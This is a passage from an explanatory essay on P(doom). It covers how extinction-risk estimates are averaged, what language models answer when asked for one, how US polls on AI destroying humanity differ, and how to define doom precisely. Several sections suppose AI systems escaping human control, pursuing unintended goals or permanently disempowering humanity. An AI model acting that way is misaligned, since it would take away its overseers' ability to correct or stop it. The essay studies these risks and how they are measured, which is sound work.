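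The reader who commented on Morris proposed asking for the order of magnitude first, with options such as 1% to 10% and 0.1% to 1%, and then letting people narrow it down. This would suit sceptics, but if the first step had only one option above 10%, it would group estimates of 15% and 90% together. A long list of tiny ranges may also suggest that tiny answers are normal, as rare reference events may.

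### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

The same set of answers can give different group figures, depending on how researchers combine them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some answers were much higher. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

A third method, besides the mean and the median, is the geometric mean of odds. It starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root, *G*, and turns that back into a probability, *G* ÷ (1 + *G*). Here is what the three methods make of five invented answers, and of small changes to them:

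| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 12.6% | 2% | 1.8% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 2.8% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 12.6% | 2% | 0.7% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 0% | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely changes if a sceptic says 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high answers. It also has the advantage that if new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the group's odds double too, which isn't true of the mean.

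Its weakness is that it depends on the digits people find hardest to give. A single 0% brings the result to zero, so analysts have to leave such answers out or replace them. In the last row, where the sceptic's answer drops from 0.01% to 0%, leaving it out more than triples the result, to 6.5%, and makes the group look more worried.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that zeros made up roughly 3% to 6% of the XPT answers on four extinction questions, and that most of them came from superforecasters. Without the zeros, the paper gives a geometric mean of 0.0055% a year for AI extinction between 2023 and 2100, or about 0.4% over the whole period. That total is close to the superforecasters' median and far below the experts'.

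Using the median avoids any special treatment of zeros, but no method of averaging can remove an effect that the format has on everyone. In the Institute's survey of the public, the median itself fell by a factor of 600,000.

### What language models answer

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to the maximum. He requested a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as needed, and a range that would contain the probability with 90% confidence.

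The median answer was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones but didn't give higher figures. More expensive models did give higher figures. Kauk, who uses price as a rough guide to capability, estimates that the figure for a typical model rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but the maximum setting raised the upper end of the range by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning.

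The models' 10% matches the median of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024, and the figure Geoffrey Hinton called "not an unreasonable estimate". This match doesn't confirm the experts' figure, because the models may be repeating it. They learned from text that includes published surveys and articles about them, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or the like. Their developers also trained them further to give acceptable answers.

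For the same reason, 241 models aren't worth 241 forecasters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The real correlation is unknown, but the models share much of their training data, so it could easily be higher.

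The higher answers from expensive models are harder to explain as repetition. Kauk says his results fit the idea that more capable models encode more knowledge about what AI can do, but don't establish it. Better models may also just have memorized more of the literature on AI risk. Withholding published estimates from a model's training would help distinguish these explanations.

A cheaper experiment would ask the models to answer in the form "1 in X" and show them the odds of dying from lightning. Kauk's 3,330 requests cost about $35. If the answers fell by several orders of magnitude, as the public's did, the format would partly explain the 10%. Answers that stayed at 10% might only reflect how often that number appeared in the models' training data.

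## What do opinion polls on AI and extinction measure?

Pollsters seldom ask the public to estimate the chance of extinction as a percentage. They offer phrases such as "somewhat likely" or "very concerned" and report how many people chose each. The results vary widely. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% of US adults thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from early summer 2026 in which 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

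American opinion probably didn't halve and then nearly triple within a year. The pollsters were measuring different things.

### Five kinds of question

- **Worry.** Pollsters ask how concerned people are. The answer mixes how likely a person thinks the event is with how bad it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can honestly be very concerned. The polling company YouGov has asked a question of this kind since 2023, and MarketingProfs reports its result for late 2024.
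- **Likelihood in words.** Yahoo/YouGov offered four answers, from "very likely" to "not likely at all". In September 2026 Politico and the research firm Public First used a scale of risk that ran from none to almost certain, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.
- **Numerical probability.** This is rare in polls of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, which it ran alongside the XPT, is one example.
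- **Agreement with a statement.** People accept or reject a claim that the pollster has written. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of this type, and Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) contains a yes-or-no version.
- **Priority.** People choose their most important issues, or rate the importance of several. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a recent AP-NORC poll with such ratings.

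In the table, quotation marks enclose the pollsters' own words, and the rest is paraphrase. All the samples are from the United States.

| Kind | Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | How concerned people are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, 2023, 20,810 adults | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| Worry | The same possibility | YouGov, 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024, 1,110 adults | 36% very or somewhat |
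| Worry | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 Sept 2026, adults | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Likelihood | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at "some point in the future" | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 Oct 2025, 1,770 adults | 20% very, 34% somewhat (53% in all, after rounding) |
| Likelihood | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
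| Likelihood | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | Politico/Public First, 13–15 Sept 2026, 2,064 adults | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Number | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, as a percentage | Forecasting Research Institute, alongside the XPT, 912 college graduates | Median 2% |
| Agreement | AI could threaten civilization | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023, adults | 61% agree |
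| Agreement | Whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons and blackmail as examples | Bullfinch Group, 6–11 Sept 2025, 2,000 adults | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
| Priority | Whether AI is among a voter's top two issues | The Argument, as above | 6% |
| Priority | How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | AP-NORC, autumn 2026, adults | About 80% extremely or very |

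### How 53% and 2% can both be right

In one survey, more than half of adults called the destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely, while in another, the median college graduate gave AI extinction a 2% chance. The biggest difference between the surveys is in their questions, though they were also taken about three years apart and the two groups differ in education.

"Somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning, and one person might use it for 60% and another for 15%. But vague wording can't explain the whole gap. At least half the graduates answered 2% or less. For 53% of a group like that to choose "likely", everyone above 2% would have to choose it, including people who had typed 3% or 5%, which are far below what the phrase usually means.

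The time window probably explains more. The graduates estimated the risk by 2100, but Yahoo/YouGov asked about any point in the future. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 2% by 2100 reaches about 23% within a thousand years and passes 50% after roughly 2,700 years. Few respondents would calculate this, but many may feel that "ever" is a very long time. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least 21% of the sample (53 − 32) thought AI would probably destroy humanity without expecting it to be mostly bad for them. Some of them presumably imagined a disaster after their own deaths. Rethink Priorities avoided this ambiguity in April 2023 by asking 2,444 US adults about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

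Other answers are harder to reconcile. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% said its effect on humanity as a whole would be mostly negative, which destroying humanity would seem to be. The question about effects offered "not sure", which 13% chose, and this may partly explain the gap. Some people may also have taken "destroy humanity" to mean the ruin of human relationships or human qualities. Shortly before, the pollsters had asked them several questions about emotional bonds, romance and sex with chatbots.

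Another possible cause is agreement bias, the tendency to accept whatever statement a pollster presents. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Those shares total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely. They could also have done so without agreement bias, because a system could conceivably escape control without being cleverer than people, and someone who takes "somewhat likely" to mean 30% can apply it to two predictions that exclude each other.

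Pollsters could measure the bias toward agreeing by giving half the sample the statement "AI will destroy humanity" and the other half "humanity will survive AI". Suppose 53% call the first likely and 65% call the second likely. Only one of the two can come true, so if "likely" means more than 50%, nobody should call both likely, and the shares shouldn't add up to more than 100%. The 18 extra points would suggest that the bias adds about nine points to each share.

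Many respondents also have no earlier opinion to report. In the Yahoo/YouGov sample, 42% had never used an AI chatbot. The published results for the question about destroying humanity have no "not sure" column, so people with no view apparently had to choose "likely" or "unlikely". Politico's poll seems to have let more of them opt out. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* also reports that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none, which brings the five answers to 85% and leaves 15% of respondents outside the scale. If 15% of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents had opted out too, in equal proportion from both sides, the result would have been 45% likely and 40% unlikely, with no majority for either.

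### Testing the wording

Comparing polls can suggest that wording matters but can't isolate its effect, because the polls may also differ in date, sample and question order. A single poll can isolate it by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. Yahoo/YouGov did this in October 2025, though for a question about the demolition of the White House's East Wing. Half the respondents read a plain description, and the other half also read a quotation in which President Trump promised that the new wing would be more beautiful than ever. Disapproval was 57% in the first group and 59% in the second, and approval was 26% in both. With about 885 people in each group, chance could easily produce a two-point difference.

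So an added sentence can have no effect, at least when people already have firm views of the person it quotes. Opinions about extinction are probably less settled and easier to change. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk became more worried in one evening, but there was no comparison group. A pollster could learn much more by randomly assigning people to read a warning from an AI researcher, a reply from a sceptic, or neither.

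Wording may determine whether fear of AI looks partisan. In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* puts the shares on each side who apparently saw at least a moderate risk at 60% and 70%. Within a week, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). "The risks of AI" can include pollution and unemployment as well as extinction, and Democrats worry much more than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment. That difference would affect answers about risks in general much more than answers about the destruction of humanity.

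### What people mention unprompted

Pollsters can't find out how often people think about extinction by asking about it directly. They need an open question, which respondents answer in their own words. The survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers used an open question, and only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts, by contrast, asked about extinction directly.

An open question about a respondent's main concern has its own bias, because it allows only one answer. A researcher who fears disinformation most and extinction second counts as not mentioning extinction. The result also depends on how answers are coded. "We won't be able to control it" could be coded as existential risk or as something milder, and with a share as small as 3%, a few dozen such decisions would visibly change the result.

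The Argument's poll shows a similar gap among voters, although its second question was about priorities in general. Jain reports that 27% of the sample thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 25% of the sample thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about one in 13 of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI in their top two.

The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", which is one explanation. They might instead think extinction is centuries away, believe that no politician can prevent it, or have more pressing problems, such as rent. Or "likely" may have been a casual answer that they wouldn't defend. Jain and a colleague suggested that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Asking voters when they expect extinction would help distinguish between these explanations.

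Polls get a much higher figure when they ask people to rate the importance of a related worry. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fewer people gave high ratings to promoting innovation (about half) or competing with China (slightly less than that). Because people can rate every goal as important, the ratings don't show which goal they would give up for another.

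### Trends and comparisons

Polls are most informative when pollsters repeat a question word for word. Any agreement bias or vagueness then affects each round in roughly the same way, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change in opinion. The share of people concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in YouGov's 2023 poll to 36% in late 2024, which is much too large a drop to be sampling error. YouGov later reported that concern rose again after March 2025.

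Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who expected more harm was 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and 53% in September 2026, after weeks of news about extinction warnings. The warnings apparently did little to change what people expect in their own lives, though they may have affected views on extinction.

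Small changes between polls need more caution. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share of Americans who think AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September sample had 1,277 people. If August's was about as large, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more roughly one time in eight.

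Treating answers to different questions as a trend would be a worse mistake. The 61% who said in 2023 that AI could threaten civilization, Yahoo/YouGov's 53% in 2025 and Politico's 63% in 2026 would suggest that fear dipped and then recovered. Adding The Argument's 27% would suggest that fear fell sharply by June 2026 and more than doubled by September.

Some surveys also compare different worries. YouGov found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. In a more recent YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found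 the same order in a poll of 2,051 adults. Some of those who say AI will destroy humanity may therefore be thinking of what people will do with it.

### What advocates and sceptics make of the numbers

Politico's 63%, the total for the three highest answers, changed meaning as it was reported. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, that is an undercount, since the 15% who saw a very small risk also think it could happen. Common Dreams' headline described the answers as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described them as terror. Interia wrote of a serious threat, although the largest group had chosen "moderate". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) instead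 understated the risk people reported, saying that about two-thirds warned of moderate risk when 37% had chosen something stronger.

Campaigners often write questions that are hard to answer with a no. Bullfinch Group's question, which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, gives weapons and blackmail as examples of what AI could be used for. Anyone who thinks a criminal might try one of these has to say yes. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), produced for the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, found that half of adults thought significant harm very likely if developers build advanced AI without proper safeguards. The condition explains much of this result, because calling safeguards "proper" implies that they are needed. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the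 most powerful systems, which is easy to support if the switch has no drawbacks.

Still, the wording doesn't seem to have created public support for regulation. When Quinnipiac, a university pollster, asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the reverse. Advocates can fairly cite these results as evidence of what the public wants, but not of how dangerous AI is.

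The figures sceptics favour, 3% of researchers and 6% of voters, measure only how many people prioritise extinction, so they don't show that hardly anyone worries about it. Sceptics may also attribute the fear to ignorance, which the available evidence doesn't support very well. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of everyone, although respondents were rating their own knowledge. Or sceptics may blame hype. Of Politico's respondents, 26% called the executives' warnings a marketing strategy and about half thought the executives sincerely believed them, but neither share is evidence about whether the warnings are true.

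Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cautions against treating majority opinion as "a good proxy for reality" on this subject. The caution is warranted because Politico's 63% is a share of people and doesn't establish what probability any of them has in mind. If every adult put the chance of extinction at 5% and considered that a moderate risk, Politico's figure would be 100%. If 37% of adults were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the figure would be only 37%, although the public's mean probability would be more than seven times as high as in the first case.

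## Should everyone ask the same question?

If pollsters, forecasters and interviewers all asked the same carefully worded question, readers could at least compare the answers. The groups haven't agreed on one, and some of the people who most dislike the term P(doom) don't want to replace it with another number.

### What could replace P(doom)

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King asks people who want to reduce the risk from AI to stop using the term. He would name the exact events he means when talking to someone who is comfortable with probabilities. With everyone else, he would leave out the number and say something like "It's risky", because campaigners persuaded the public to worry about climate change and nuclear war without leading with probabilities. He also thinks the term has become a sign of group membership. People worried about AI celebrate when someone in power uses it,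 and their opponents dismiss them all as "doomers".

One reply to King gives the example of two people who both think humanity will very probably lose control to AI permanently, though neither expects AI to kill everyone. The first says her P(doom) is 90%. The second counts only AI killing everyone as doom, so he says 5% and adds that AI is worth the risk. She concludes that he thinks a loss of control is unlikely. They actually disagree about whether AI's benefits would justify losing control, but their answers make it look as if they disagree about what will happen.

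Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes the term. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Someone who answers "test every model before release" has a different picture of how the danger works from someone who answers "stop building them". But other LessWrong users pointed out that his question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, or how small the remaining risk must be for extinction to count as prevented. One preferred to ask for separate probabilities of AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value. Another had met people who put extinction at 20%, takeover at 50% and P(doom) at about 45%.

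Some of King's readers want estimates to use quantities that anyone can measure, such as a fall of a stated size in the world's population, its economic output or an index of democracy. People with different values could then answer the same question. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might not call a painless end to all life a catastrophe, but would still agree that the population had fallen to zero.

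Carlsmith shows how hard it is to be precise enough. His six premises include a date and a dollar threshold, yet he calls them "imprecisely operationalized" and warns readers that his imprecise concepts might mislead them.

The Forecasting Research Institute already uses fixed definitions in its LEAP surveys. In September 2026 it also launched a dashboard, described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), for which leading AI models make weekly forecasts of disasters of several sizes. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the disasters range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The models put the chance of AI causing the largest of these at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford likes this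 approach mainly because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

Fixed questions also give a debate a starting point. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people in policy discussions often assume the risks are big enough to matter without saying what they believe. With published figures for a defined event, someone who is much more worried than the experts can say so and explain what they think the experts missed.

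### Objections to a single wording

A precise question can leave out much of what people fear, as Carlsmith acknowledges his does. The gap is wider for a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the question depends on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the forecast, but they think the definition is too watered down to mean much for policy. Someone who reads only the question's title could easily think the forecasters predicted something far more dramatic.

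A standard question might also favour the outcomes whose harm is easiest to count. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Under that definition, if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Nobody can do the same calculation for a bloodless takeover, so it might get less attention even from people who think it more likely. Economic output wouldn't measure the harm either, because an economy run by AI systems could reach a new high every year while people controlled none of it.

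A panel could judge outcomes that nobody can count. LEAP already does something similar for AGI by asking forecasters what most of the panel will agree on. The Institute could ask whether most panelists will say, in 2040, that people can no longer take back control from AI systems. The panel would be useless after a complete takeover if the AI systems controlled what its members said, but it could still judge a partial takeover.

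A fixed question can also become outdated. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast may even have been right, but they didn't think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A question about AI written today could miss the main danger of 2035 in the same way, and rewriting it would make the new answers impossible to compare with the old ones.

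The usual remedy is to ask both wordings in the same round of a survey. Suppose a random half of respondents answer the old question, with a mean of 9%, and the other half answer the new one, with a mean of 12%. If the mean for the new question is 14% a year later, the estimate has risen by two points, not the five suggested by comparing it with the old question. AI Impacts did something like this in 2022, when it added more explicit questions and kept the long-run question beside them. Questions that name only a result, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, should also stay usable longer than questions that name a mechanism.

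The vague term also has defenders. The host of *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI risk, asks his guests for their P(doom), and more than a third either give a number below 10% or above 90% or dispute that such a probability makes sense. He concedes that the answer may contain only about one bit of information, but considers it the most important bit. In one debate on the show, the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball said less than 0.1%, and the host thought this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy.

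A large gap between two estimates may well reflect a real disagreement, but it isn't proof of one. The two people in the reply to King were 85 points apart and expected the same future. An interviewer can avoid this confusion by asking straight afterwards what the guest counts as doom, which takes ten seconds. Harford doubts that exchanging these figures is a good way to begin. A bare number also doesn't show what a person has learned. If a pessimist goes from 98% to 87.5% after reading about a new safety method, listeners who hear only the second figure probably won't guess how good the news was. The odds of doom have fallen from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, and the same evidence would take someone who started at 50% down to 12.5%.

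Even perfect wording can get lost when people repeat an estimate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate and a few sentences later gives the date as 2030. A well-known standard would help a little. For example, newspapers seldom explain that an inflation rate covers twelve months, because readers and reporters already assume it.

Most of these objections are good reasons not to rely on one question, but they are weaker against a short list of questions. An interviewer or pollster could ask for the probability, by 2100, of extinction, of permanent takeover by AI systems, and of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Each answer would take into account any prevention the respondent expects. Anyone could add questions, and readers could see which fears the list still omitted.

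### Would a clear question have a trustworthy answer?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection. They think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that better definitions wouldn't change that. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

Insurers estimate risks from records of similar events. No event resembles extinction by AI, and the usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can help when there are no records of the event itself. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a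 comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. A sceptic might accept it from someone with an excellent record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is very hard to tell from people's records whether they overestimate the chances of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

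Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of events, since only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1-in-10,000 chance, most likely none will happen. Someone who gave each event a 1% chance should have expected that result only 5% of the time. So organisers could catch a habit of exaggerating small risks. The lack of events similar to an AI catastrophe is a harder problem, because someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning may still be bad at estimating deaths from AI.

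This matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom, and a guess isn't enough. They favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the true risk is negligible. But in the preface to a 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that numerical forecasts are generally a good thing, and that Narayanan advises LEAP.

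Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This criticism mostly misses their argument, because they largely accept that unique events can have probabilities and object only that nobody has good grounds for assigning one to AI catastrophe.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had a better reply, that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how they know which way a policy would move it. Their argument that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom may settle who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't support their prediction.

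Defenders of forecasting also cite successes with unusual events. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still insisted that it wouldn't happen. This is a good argument for using numbers in foreign policy, but a weaker one for using them to estimate the risk of extinction by AI, which, unlike invasion, has no precedent.

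How precise an estimate governments need depends on their threshold for acting. One of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. Suppose a law would cut the risk by a tenth and is worth passing only if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points. The law is then worth passing if the risk is at least 1%. Both of the reader's figures are above that, so the difference between them doesn't affect the decision. But in the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so a government would pass the law if it believed the experts and reject it if it believed the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong in cases like this one.

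### Ambiguity and ignorance

A P(doom) estimate given without a definition can mislead because listeners don't know what the speaker means by "doom", and because the speaker doesn't know what will happen. Defining the term fixes only the first problem. The XPT gave everyone the same definition of extinction, but a quarter of the AI experts still answered 12% or more while a quarter of the superforecasters answered close to zero. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues describe also stayed far apart on a single precisely defined question.

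Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave 111 AI experts a single definition of AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Their answers still formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 2.9 for academics. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so the exact gap is uncertain. Field also left "catastrophic risks" undefined, so experts who disagreed about whether such risks are overstated may partly have understood the term differently. Differences in meaning are a weaker explanation for the disagreement about turning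 AI systems off, which seems to be about how those systems will behave.

Some researchers are trying to work out which evidence would reduce the ignorance. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions, chosen for how informative the answers would be about the risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to describe what rigorous modelling of AI risk should look like. They produced an agenda of open questions, which suggests that a validated method is still some way off.

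### Rewriting "my P(doom) is 20%"

Two invented people, Hanna and Ivan, show how much a definition can do. Hanna says her P(doom) is 20%, and Ivan says his is 2%. When a friend asks Hanna what she means, she gives a fuller version:

*There is a 20% chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future* (outcome) *by the end of 2100* (window) *because AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended* (route), *if AGI arrives by 2060* (condition) *and governments and companies do no more to prevent that outcome than they do today* (assumed response).

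Ivan had something else in mind. His 2% was for extinction by 2050, through any use or failure of AI, with no condition about AGI and with all the precautions he expects people to take. The friend changes one part of his question at a time until it matches Hanna's:

| Ivan's question | His answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 2% |
| By 2100 instead of 2050 | 3% |
| Supposing that AGI arrives by 2060 | 5% |
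| Only through loss of control, not misuse or war | 4% |
| Including permanent disempowerment | 8% |
| Supposing no more prevention than today | 12% |

(The third answer follows from the second because Ivan gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2060 and sees no danger this century if it doesn't: 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5%.)

Hanna's and Ivan's estimates began 18 points apart and are now eight points apart, though neither has changed their mind about anything. Changing the parts in a different order would alter the size of each step but not the final 12%.

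The remaining eight points look like a real disagreement. Hanna and Ivan now both assume that AGI arrives by 2060, so they can't be disagreeing about that. They may disagree about how often training produces systems with unintended goals, or about how easily people could stop such a system. Research could bring them closer on either point. Until it does, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that neither can justify their number to a sceptic, and using the fuller wording doesn't address that objection.

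A little of the gap may still come from wording, because the assumed response is the hardest part to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with climate change, where it is fairly clear what a company would do if nobody cared about emissions. But AI companies have to make their systems controllable and reliable to sell them, so ordinary product development overlaps with safety work. Hanna might count that work as part of "no more than they do today" and expect it to grow with sales, while Ivan might expect it to stay at its present level.

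Defining the question can also uncover a disagreement. A third person, Jonas, had also said 20%, so Hanna assumed that he agreed with her. He meant the chance of extinction at any date and by any route, given the preventive efforts he expects. When he answers Hanna's question, he says 45%, which is much further from her answer than Ivan's is.
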